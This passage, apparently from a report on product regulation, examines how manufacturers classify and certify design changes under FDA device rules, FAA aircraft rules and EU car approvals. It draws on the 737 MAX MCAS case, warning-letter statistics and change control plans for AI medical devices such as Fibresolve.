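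Suppose the bracket holds the motor that pushes the plunger in a syringe pump. The bracket doesn't change the energy source or the controls, so the manufacturer goes to the risk questions. If a lighter bracket could flex and disturb the flow of the drug, the change significantly alters an existing risk and needs a new 510(k). If the manufacturer instead calculates that the bracket is stiff enough and the design passes the usual tests, it may write a letter to file.

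The bracket's unusual shape could complicate this. The old strength test may load the bracket where the old design was weakest, but the new design may be weakest somewhere else. An engineer who notices this will want a new test, and needing a new test suggests that the manufacturer needs a new 510(k). An engineer who doesn't notice will run the old test, see a pass and file the letter, so the more careful engineer ends up with more regulatory work.

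If the manufacturer also switches from machining the bracket to 3D printing it, the materials chart applies too. Since the part never touches the patient or the drug, the decision under that chart again depends on performance. An implanted drug pump would normally have premarket approval, so the same bracket change would need a supplement if it affected safety or effectiveness. In the EU, the notified body would probably see the new bracket in a hospital pump only if it sampled that pump's file.

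UN Regulation 17 sets strength tests for car seats and their anchor points. If the information package describes the bracket, a European manufacturer must report the change, and the approval authority would probably require new tests and issue an extension. If the package leaves the bracket out, Article 33 does not require the manufacturer to report the change. In the US, the manufacturer certifies the seat itself, and there is no approval authority to notify.

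| Where the bracket is | Who sorts the change | Likely result | Who outside the company knows before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control actuator | Manufacturer | Major change | Aviation authority, unless a company unit acts for it |
| Aircraft cabin partition | Manufacturer | Possibly minor | Possibly nobody |
| US syringe pump | Manufacturer | Letter to file or new 510(k) | Nobody for a letter, the FDA for a 510(k) |
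| EU car seat | Approval authority, if the package covers the bracket | Extension with new tests | Approval authority |
| US car seat | Nobody | Manufacturer certifies compliance | Nobody |

### When manufacturers sort wrongly

The FDA's published warning letters to companies it believes have broken the rules contain detailed accounts of disputed decisions. In *ICU Medical MARCS-CMS 702535* (2025), the agency objected to changes to two infusion pumps that it had last cleared in 2011 and 2013. Some of the changes were software fixes for faults behind a Class I recall, the most serious kind. In April 2023, the company assessed one update and found new or significantly modified risks. Its own procedure then required a 510(k), but it wrote a letter to file instead. It had also added a label stating that the FDA had not reviewed the software, which the agency said was not enough.

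That decision was wrong by the company's own rules. FDA's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 727803* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. In October 2022, three months after the FDA cleared its heart-monitoring software, the company added a function for silencing alarms. It answered no to the flowchart's question about control mechanisms, so it wrote a letter to file. The FDA thought the answer should have been yes, because staff could miss a life-threatening event if an alarm was silenced. Inspectors arrived in February 2026, 40 months after the change. A team that shipped an update every two weeks would have released about 87 more versions in that time.

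The law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) covers the twelve device warning letters from April to June 2026 that the FDA had posted by early September. In six of them, the FDA alleged that a modification needed a new 510(k). One went to BMC Medical, a Beijing maker of breathing devices for sleep apnoea. The FDA apparently never inspected BMC for this case and relied on what it found at the company's US importer. In another letter that quarter, the FDA objected to new sizes of sleep sack for the SNOO, a motorised bassinet.

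The longest count comes from *A note too far* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises companies on these decisions. Innolitics used AI to classify 3,612 warning letters in the FDA's database and found 64 in which the agency rejected a manufacturer's judgement that a change to an authorised device needed no new submission. There were two in 2021 and sixteen in 2023, then about fifteen a year. Software was involved in 7 of the 40 letters from 2021 to 2024 and in 7 of the 24 since. None of the 64 clearly concerned a company that had retrained an AI model and written a letter to file, although Innolitics notes that such devices are new and inspections lag by years.

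Innolitics compares the 64 letters with the "tens of thousands" of letters to file that it says the industry writes each year, and concludes that the system works. It gives no source for the larger number. Even if that number is right, dividing one by the other doesn't give an error rate, because the 64 are only the cases that inspectors found, thought serious and took as far as a public letter. As Innolitics points out, companies settle other disputes quietly after an inspection, and inspectors never open some files.

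### Small changes that add up

Small changes can add up to a large one. If each of six redesigns makes a bracket 5 percent weaker than the version before it, the final bracket is about 26 percent weaker than the original. The FDA's approach is to compare every changed device with the version it last cleared, rather than with the previous version. When the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k).

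The rule is sound, but it gets harder to follow as changes multiply, because the manufacturer has to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. Ten changes make 45 pairs that might interact, such as a lighter bracket and a more powerful motor, and a hundred make 4,950. Engineers can quickly dismiss most pairs, but they still have to notice the ones that matter.

US aircraft rules require earlier changes to be considered in some decisions but not others. When the FAA decides whether a change is "significant", which affects the version of the regulations that the changed aircraft must meet, it considers all relevant earlier changes. The definition of a minor change does not require this. For European cars, the authority must check the whole vehicle type against current rules seven years after the latest update to its information package. Read literally, this means a model whose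 package is updated every year never reaches the check. The authority sees each update, but it can approve many in a row without rechecking the whole vehicle.

The number of changes also affects how carefully anyone reads the files. Suppose a proper assessment takes an engineer four hours. A company with 20 changes a month needs about half of one engineer's time, and a company with 1,000 needs about 25 engineers. A manager with only five will be tempted to let software fill in the flowchart. Nihon Kohden's decision depended on one yes-or-no answer, and a program could produce a thousand such answers in an afternoon, each with a plausible paragraph of reasoning. The FDA's thresholds would be the same, but no person would be making the judgments they depend on.

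### The case for self-sorting

Manufacturers know their products better than any certifier does. If they record a change in a letter to file instead of seeking new approval, they must still test it. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA argues that its quality rules, which require companies to review, test and record design changes, can reasonably assure safety for many changes without a new submission. Submitting every change to the agency would also slow the important reviews.

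In 2011 the FDA drafted new guidance on when a change needs a 510(k). Industry feared a flood of new submissions, and the reaction was so hostile that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw the draft and start again, according to the National Law Review. When the FDA tried again, it said it did not intend any significant change of policy.

Companies also have reasons to be careful. iRhythm, which makes wearable heart monitors, received a warning letter in May 2023 that covered, among other things, changes it had documented in letters to file. It agreed to submit two new 510(k)s and received clearances in October 2024, 17 months after the warning. A company can avoid this by using the Special 510(k), a shorter submission for some changes to a manufacturer's own device, which Innolitics says has a 30-day clock. Still, a 510(k) always imposes an immediate burden, while a wrong letter to file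 causes problems years later, if at all.

For routine changes in modest numbers, it seems right to let manufacturers decide which ones need new approval, and no certifier has the staff to take over those decisions. Whether this would still work with far more changes depends on how often manufacturers decide wrongly, which can't be measured from warning letters. A certifier could estimate the error rate by drawing letters to file at random and having its own reviewers repeat the decisions. By the 3/p rule, if the reviewers found no mistakes in 300 files, the certifier could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. At 1,000 changes a month, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly ten wrong decisions a month.

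## Testing only what changed

Retesting the whole product for every change that needs approval would be safest, but few companies could then afford to change anything. Certifiers in all three industries therefore accept delta certification, which combines new evidence for the change and the area it affects with the old evidence for the rest.

### Tracing the affected area

The manufacturer describes how the new design differs from the approved one, identifies the area the change affects, tests that area, and lists the earlier evidence that still covers everything else. Testing is the most expensive step, but mistakes in identifying the affected area do the most harm, because nobody rechecks the parts that were wrongly left out.

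A committee of manufacturers and trade associations that advises the FAA has written a detailed method for finding this area. Its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, submitted on 8 July 2026, recommends that companies break an aircraft down into components, functions and characteristics and classify each one.

| Category | Meaning | What the company must do |
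|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The company changed it on purpose | Show compliance again |
| Indirectly affected | Nobody altered it, but the conditions it experiences have changed | Show compliance again |
| Undetermined | Nobody knows yet | Investigate until it fits another category |
| Unaffected | Its conditions are the same as before | Keep the old evidence |

Suppose a manufacturer gives an airliner a new wing. The wing is directly affected, and the section of fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because the wing now passes different loads into it. Engineers don't yet know whether the fuselage further forward and aft is affected, so they fix strain gauges along it and fly test manoeuvres. If the readings from the aft fuselage match those from the old aircraft, the engineers have found the boundary of the affected area. Otherwise, they extend the area and measure further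 out.

The final certification plan must classify every part as affected or unaffected. If nobody investigates a part, or the results are inconclusive, it counts as affected. This is a good default because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company. The committee concedes that in many complex systems, proving that nothing has changed takes about as much work as showing compliance again. A company with hundreds of changes would therefore be tempted to call parts unaffected at the start. The method is also weakest at that stage, because engineers investigate only the parts that somebody thought to doubt.

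Old test results can still count inside the affected area. If engineers once tested a fuselage frame to 40 percent above its expected load, and the new wing raises that load by 10 percent, the old test still covers the frame. The committee would classify the frame as affected anyway, so someone would have to check it, but the company could cite the old test as evidence.

Some safety rules apply to the whole aircraft, which widens the affected area further. Replacing a cockpit display physically affects the display, its mounting and its wiring. But a failed display could also mislead the pilots, so the system safety rule adds everything that contributes to that failure. A new wireless access point adds any flight-critical component on the same data network. A flight deck upgrade doesn't add the landing gear's actuators, because they couldn't contribute to a display failure.

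In an earlier draft, the committee let companies consider cost when drawing the boundary. A working group of aviation authorities objected, and the committee agreed to separate the two. Companies would first work out what a change affects, and only then ask for relief if the resulting work was out of proportion.

### Which version of the rules applies

Aircraft rules get stricter over time, so when a model approved under the 1967 rules is changed, someone has to decide how far the new version must meet the current ones. In the US, the changed product rule, in sections 21.19 and 21.101 of the aviation regulations, governs this decision. According to the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the change and the area it affects must meet the latest rules unless an exception applies. The exceptions depend largely on how extensive the change is.

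| Type of change | Test | Example | Rules it must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | The company would have to show compliance for practically the whole aircraft again | An aeroplane goes from four engines to two | The latest rules for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |
| Significant | The general configuration, principles of construction or assumptions behind the certificate no longer hold | An unpressurised fuselage becomes pressurised | The latest rules for the change and its affected area, with some exceptions |
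| Not significant | None of the above | A helicopter gets emergency floats | Older rules, as far back as those in the existing certificate, if they are adequate |

The general configuration is the basic layout of the aircraft, and the principles of construction are its materials and manufacturing processes. The July 2026 addendum gives the example of changing a whole wing from metal to 3D-printed material, which would be a significant change. Making the same change to an individual part would not be significant. An AI tool could therefore completely redesign a bracket without making a significant change to the aircraft. The company would still have to show that the bracket and its affected area were safe, but it could use the older rules.

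Even after a significant change, a company can use an older rule for part of the affected area if the latest rule would add little safety or would be impractical. In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer installs a new type of engine. The engine controls must meet the latest system safety rule, but existing systems that engineers only adapted for the new engine can stay under the previous version.

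The committee would call compliance impractical if it added technical risk, or took effort beyond the scope of the change, without a matching gain in safety. The company would also have to show that the aircraft was adequately safe without complying. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose a rule requiring public comment before it grants an exception for impracticality. The committee would let the FAA skip public comment if it judged the proposed safety level high enough that comments were unlikely to add anything. That would weaken the reform, because the public would be commenting on that same judgement.

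Small changes that add up are a problem here too. The FAA already has to count earlier changes when deciding whether a new one is significant, and the committee wants the guidance to define this more clearly. The committee's proposed examples treat a weight increase of about 10 percent as significant for a helicopter. Three successive 9 percent increases would each fall below this threshold but together make the helicopter about 30 percent heavier.

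However, someone has to notice the combined effect of the changes. According to the FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an FAA project manager normally makes a preliminary finding on whether a change is significant, and a more senior office confirms it. This process covers only major changes, while minor ones automatically count as not significant. A company could therefore make a thousand minor changes without prompting anyone to add them up.

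The authorities' working group wanted stricter rules to influence the decision as well. If regulators had tightened the fuel tank rules since the original approval, for example, a new wing might count as significant for that reason. The committee disagreed. It argued that authorities would apply this inconsistently, and that the cost of meeting every new rule could discourage companies from improving older aircraft. It proposed removing the wording that supports the authorities' reading and adding that companies can't use older rules that are inadequate. Of the 23 voting members, all from industry, 16 agreed with the addendum as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, and one didn't vote.

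The authorities also proposed a "reference type design", a fixed version against which the FAA would judge whether accumulated changes had become substantial. The committee doesn't generally favour this idea but described how it could work. A company could adopt a newer reference version only after showing that the whole aircraft met a single, consistent set of rules. Because of that requirement, the reference type design would limit drift better than the other proposals.

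### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the 737's 12th derivative model, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the original certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the MAX met a mixture of rules from 1967 onwards, with exceptions for about 40 regulations. Its system for alerting pilots to faults was not designed to meet all of the latest alerting rule.

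The MAX had new engines and tended to pitch up at high angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, originally for steep turns at high speed. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system for adjusting the stabiliser, so the agency focused on other areas, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing also indicated that MCAS would rarely activate. On that assumption, it gave the system a less critical safety rating and so avoided more complex assessments, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

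During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed stalls and gave it more power. Gates (2019) reported in the Seattle Times that the original safety analysis assumed the software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, while the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) reported that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change.

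The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they didn't know, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Shortly after the change, the FAA approved removing MCAS from the pilot manuals, and the person who approved it hadn't heard about the change either.

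Both crashes appear to have involved MCAS acting on false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In its summary of the review that returned the MAX to service, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, MCAS's ability to reset and issue repeated commands, and its power over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The first crash was in October 2018. The FAA began reviewing its certification of MCAS more than two months later, and the second crash followed in March 2019.

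Boeing didn't change the angle-of-attack sensors, and none of its changes affected them, so they were outside the affected area. But the aircraft now depended on them much more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certifiers also consider "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

The review also found that Boeing's submissions dealt with each change separately and never assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing didn't consistently update the safety assessments as the design evolved. Nobody flagged MCAS for extra study of how pilots would react to it, so nobody designed tests for this. Boeing had assumed that pilots would act immediately to reduce high control forces, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond as expected.

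How much of this was the method's fault is debatable. If Boeing had told the certification engineers about the 2016 change, they would probably have given MCAS a more severe hazard rating, and a single sensor would have been hard to defend. But even before 2016, the method gave nobody a reason to look at the sensors. The review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for discrete changes but not for cumulative effects, system integration or human factors.

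Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. Reforming the rule has taken longer. Congress ordered a review of it in a 2020 law that also required Boeing and other manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG recommended updating the rule to deal with new technology in old models. The OIG still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash.

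The committee's proposed method would probably have caught the sensor problem. Its system safety criterion extends the affected area to everything that contributes to a failure, which would include the sensor because it feeds data to MCAS. The committee's examples of software changes are less reassuring. Its helicopter examples list flight-deck software updates as not significant because such changes "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". The committee adds conditions, such as leaving the crew's interface unchanged, but MCAS was a software function that introduced such a hazard.

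### Tracing a change through software

Aviation has a more formal way of tracing changes to software. DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the FAA accepts for showing that airborne software is sound, requires links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When a company modifies the software, it has to determine which areas are affected, a step called change impact analysis, and verify them again. Engineers follow the links, then check which other functions use the changed data, what the changed code calls, and whether the program still runs within its time and memory limits.

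Suppose an engineer changes a program to smooth altitude readings by averaging the last eight instead of the last four. An average of N readings lags behind the newest one by (N − 1)/2 readings. With 20 readings a second, the delay grows from 75 to 175 milliseconds. The smoothing code passes its tests, and nobody has changed the autopilot, but the autopilot now reacts to older data and could start to overcorrect. Engineers could find the problem by checking which functions use the altitude reading, but not by comparing the old and new lines of code.

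This method suits small edits. If an engineer changes 30 lines in a module of 5,000, most of the links stay valid. An AI coding tool might add the same feature by rewriting the whole module. The new version may be cleaner, but every link into the module is now in doubt, and the company has to verify all of it again. For the most critical software, this includes showing that each condition in each decision can independently affect the decision's outcome. A company can keep most of its evidence and avoid much of this work by instructing the tool to make the smallest edit that does the job and rejecting anything larger, though it would lose some of the tool's benefit.

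### Medical devices and their ancestors

A US medical device cleared by 510(k) relies on evidence from its predicate, which may rely on an earlier predicate. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant that the FDA cleared without a clinical study, and found 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after too many patients needed repeat surgery.

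Each clearance in a chain like this might be reasonable on its own. Comparing changes with the last cleared version limits drift between submissions, but every new clearance changes the point of comparison. If each device may be slightly worse than the last, quality can decline along the chain, which is called bio-creep. Even if quality doesn't decline, the 95th device may share little with the ones that doctors studied most closely.

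Devices with premarket approval rely on a series of supplements instead. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted the supplements for pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and similar heart devices from 1979 to 2012. The FDA had granted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 percent of the supplements changed the device's design or materials, at least in a minor way, or roughly 28 per original approval. The study also examined 64 of the 180-day supplements, the route for significant changes, that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, and found that only 15 included new data from patients.

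The count alone doesn't show that patients were worse off. Most supplements didn't change the design or materials, and a laboratory test may be enough for a new battery connector. But some changes fail in ways that laboratory tests miss. In 2004 the FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, through a supplement and without a trial in patients. Medtronic stopped selling it in October 2007 because the wires were fracturing. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000.

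A clinical trial might not have caught the problem either. Medtronic told doctors that 97.7 percent of the wires were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1 percent for an older model. A trial would have needed about 1,250 patients in each group, followed for 30 months, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Requiring such a trial for every change to a heart device would have kept many good improvements from patients, but it might have been justified for a thinner wire that has to bend with every heartbeat.

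In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 2 percent of the AI devices then on the FDA's list reported being retrained on new data, while nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The figures are a couple of years old and leave out any retraining that manufacturers recorded only in their own files.

The researchers also tested models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining a model on a new hospital's images recovered the loss but made the model significantly worse at the original hospital. Retraining can change any of a model's answers, so the manufacturer can't assume that the old test results still hold for patients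 the retraining wasn't meant to affect.

### When effects spread

Delta certification relies on effects staying close to the change or spreading along paths that engineers know. Optimisers, programs that search for the best design within set limits, make this assumption less reliable because they tend to replace a whole part at once. An engineer who wants a lighter bracket might thin one flange, so old measurements of the rest remain useful. An optimiser generates a new shape from the loads and bolt holes, so measurements of the old bracket's interior no longer apply, and the engineer has to check how the new bracket interacts with everything around it.

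Suppose an optimiser redesigns the bracket that holds a hydraulic line, making it stronger but 30 percent less stiff. A line on a bracket vibrates most at its natural frequency, which is proportional to the square root of the ratio of stiffness to mass. If most of the mass is in the line, the total mass barely changes, and a natural frequency of 120 hertz falls to 120 × √0.7, or about 100 hertz. If the hydraulic pump pulses at 100 hertz, the line will shake until it cracks. The new bracket would pass its strength test and fit the same bolts, but the line would fail even though nobody had changed it.

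The usual answer is modular design with stable interfaces. Engineers divide the product into modules and specify how each one must interact with its neighbours. As long as a new module meets the specification, they don't need to test the neighbours again. The specification would need to include stiffness as well as the bolt pattern for the bracket, and timing as well as data format for software. Some avionics computers enforce part of the specification by giving each program its own memory and share of processing time, so that a faulty program can't take either from another.

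Modularity reduces testing because it limits how far the effects of a change spread. Suppose each part an engineer re-examines leads to r further parts on average. In a large product, one change then requires re-examining about 1/(1 − r) parts in total, which is two parts if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the work can spread to most of the product.

But an interface specification contains only what somebody thought to write down. Human engineers preserve many unwritten properties out of habit, such as using roughly the same amount of metal in roughly the same places. An optimiser can change anything its instructions don't cover, and sacrificing an unwritten property may even improve its result, as it did with the bracket's stiffness. A stable interface also doesn't help if the rest of the product starts to use it differently. The 737's angle-of-attack sensors sent the same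 kind of signal as before, and the problem was how MCAS used it.

Optimisation also uses up the spare strength that makes old evidence reusable. A bracket that can carry 40 percent more than its expected load doesn't need a new test when a change elsewhere adds 10 percent to that load, but if an optimiser has trimmed the margin to 5 percent, the same change requires a new bracket. Making one part more efficient can therefore enlarge the area affected by later changes to other parts.

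Merging parts removes the interfaces between them. The fuel nozzle tip in the 737 MAX's engines is a single 3D-printed piece that replaced about 20 parts and weighs about 25 percent less. It also has fewer joints that can fail. But a change to any feature of the tip is now a change to the whole tip, and engineers have fewer places to stop tracing the effects of that change.

Some missed effects are inevitable, and they accumulate. If a company has a 0.5 percent chance of overlooking an effect each time it makes a change, the chance of at least one oversight in 200 changes is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If the company also tests the whole product after every 20 changes, and that test catches any oversight, the chance that one is present at any given check falls to under 10 percent.

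A software company can often run its entire automated test suite overnight after every change, so it doesn't have to guess which of those tests matter. The suite still covers only the requirements that engineers wrote tests for, and would not have flagged the use of a single sensor. A full retest of a wing or a heart lead can take years, which is too long to repeat after every few changes.

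## Approving future changes in advance

Delta certification reduces the testing for a change, but someone still has to review each change that matters. Makers of US medical devices can avoid some of those reviews with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes changes they have not made yet and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan once, together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. A company that retrains an AI model every month could otherwise need twelve submissions a year, each taking months to review.

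### The legal basis

The FDA used the idea in small ways before it had a name. The agency's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) gives the example of expiry dates, which a company can generally extend without a new 510(k) if it repeats the test method from its original clearance. The FDA proposed change control plans for AI software in 2019 and authorised the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

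Under section 515C, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The plan must describe "planned changes" that would otherwise have needed such a submission. A device on the 510(k) route must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA can set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the changed device does not work as intended.

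Another clause limits bio-creep. A company that uses an existing device as the predicate for a new one must compare the new one with the version that the FDA itself cleared or approved, not a version later changed under a plan.

### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current US guidance on plans for AI devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), known as N90. Both divide a plan into three parts, with slightly different names. The example in the table is invented.

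| Part | What it contains | Example: a program that flags strokes on brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Each planned change, the reason for it and its limits | Retrain the same model on scans from two more makes of scanner, up to four times a year |
| Test protocol | The data, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the update will reach users | Find at least 90 percent of strokes in 1,000 scans the model has never seen, then notify hospitals |
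| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | Better results on new scanners could mean worse results on old ones, so report each make separately |

N90 asks for pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound, clinically meaningful and suited to the risk. The tests should also cover requirements that the change might affect unintentionally. The manufacturer has to explain whether every hospital will get the same update and whether the software will update itself. There are few precedents for self-updating devices. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device as of late 2024.

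The FDA's 2024 draft recommends that a plan include "only a few, specific modifications" and warns that the agency may be unable to judge a plan with many changes, or with changes spread across different aspects of the device. A plan therefore saves the most work when a company expects to repeat the same kind of change. Fifty unrelated changes would need fifty protocols, and reviewing those protocols in advance may take as long as reviewing the changes one at a time.

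### When a change fails or does not fit

FDA staff explained how to use an authorised plan in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). If the plan lists the change, and the manufacturer followed the plan's methods and met its pass marks, the manufacturer releases the update and records the analysis in its own files. Otherwise the change goes back to the ordinary rules, which in most cases means a new submission. The August 2025 guidance also has a decision flowchart (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

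Under N90, a plan needs a mechanism that stops any update that misses its pass marks, and the company has to document the failure. Releasing the update anyway would deviate from the plan. According to the FDA's 2024 draft, that would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The manufacturer answers both questions itself, as it does when it writes a letter to file. But whether a retrained model found 90 percent of the strokes is much less open to interpretation than whether a change "could significantly affect" safety. An inspector who opens the file three years later can redo the calculation. This is probably the greatest strength of plans, but it depends on someone having chosen the right tests at the start.

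A plan also applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the company makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new submission and has to establish the plan again. Revising the plan usually requires a submission too, although a Special 510(k) may be enough. A product whose design changes often could lose its plan repeatedly because of unrelated changes.

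### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF, and doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure of the diagnosis. The FDA authorised Fibresolve, along with a change plan, through the De Novo route in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. The paper's listed affiliations include Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA.

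Version 1 analyzed only the scan. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The program combines the two models' results, but uses version 1 if any of the three extra inputs is missing. The change went beyond routine retraining because it added a new type of model and new inputs.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original device and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

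| Measure | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of IPF patients it identifies) | Significantly above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly rules out) | Significantly above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity from version 1 | No worse than −10 points | | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity from version 1 | No worse than −10 points | | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

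Version 2 passed, but the improvement was small. It found 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, three more than version 1, and correctly ruled out three more of the patients without it. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. It seems safe to conclude that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, which is what the plan required.

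On these patients, the 30 percent floor was stricter than the 10-point margin, which looks loose for a test that finds only 41 percent of cases. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients to show that its true sensitivity is above 30 percent, so it could miss only one more patient than version 1 did. The margin alone would have allowed it to miss about four more. The floor is that strict only because the sample is small. With ten times as many patients, a version that found 34 percent of cases would probably have passed both marks. A certifier who approves a plan like this should check which versions could pass on the planned sample, as well as the pass marks.

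IMVARIA tested the update on the same 300 patients used to test version 1. They came from two US sites, with records gathered between 2005 and 2018, and 86 percent were White. Reusing them allows a clean comparison between versions, but gives no information about newer scanners or other hospitals, and each further reuse raises the odds that some later version passes by luck. Both versions found only 12 percent of the IPF cases among patients whose lung function was still good.

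Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reasonably argue that rerunning a fixed set of cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. Half of these patients waited 213 days or more between their first assessment and a final diagnosis, so a new study would have needed months of follow-up after enrolling its last patient, just to confirm a change that affected ten results in 300.

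### Why a plan can't change what the device is for

US law and N90 both limit a plan to the device's existing intended use. On the 510(k) route, this is because the device is compared with a predicate, and a device with a new intended use is no longer equivalent to the old one. Fibresolve's figures also show a statistical reason for the limit.

In the test group, 28 percent of the patients had IPF. When version 2 indicated the disease, it was right 59 percent of the time. If a company offered the same program for screening a general population where one person in 1,000 had IPF, only about one in 270 positive results would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The program would still meet the pass marks but be nearly useless, because the marks suit only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a lung disease.

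N90 allows some widening within the intended use. For example, a company might retrain a model on newer data to cover more of an existing patient population. Moving a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale would generally need a new submission, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*. Even if the sensor or software stayed the same, patients would get the result without going through a doctor.

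### Why so few manufacturers have one

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found predetermined change control plans for 28, or 17 percent. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026), published later in JAMA Health Forum, identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4 percent, had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

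These results are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, even though the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. The two teams probably counted different things as a plan. On either count, most AI devices don't have a plan.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to manage a changing model as the FDA expects, and that the guidance is still recent. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which makes inexperience a weaker explanation for the low use. They attribute it to "unidentified barriers".

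N90 lists several challenges with getting future changes approved in advance. Including a plan for those changes makes the first submission longer and more expensive to prepare, which can delay the first sale. It also gives the regulator more to review, sometimes under a legal deadline that isn't extended for the extra work. If the company later wants to revise the plan, it may have to submit again. Someone has to keep track of the accumulated changes and confirm that the evidence still supports the device. Countries also differ in whether they accept plans and in which changes need approval, so one plan may not work everywhere. IMDRF suggests avoiding a launch delay by attaching the plan to the first change submission instead of the original application.

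The published counts also leave out some plans that companies proposed. According to Healthcare Dive, if the FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve problems with a plan, the agency can authorise the device after the company withdraws the plan. That device would then be counted as having no plan.

There may be a simpler reason. Wu and colleagues found that very few AI devices had reported any retraining, and a company that doesn't expect to retrain its model gains little from a plan. A company that makes only small changes can use letters to file. If AI tools make frequent updates cheap, plans should become more attractive, though nobody has yet tested whether the FDA could review several hundred plans a year.

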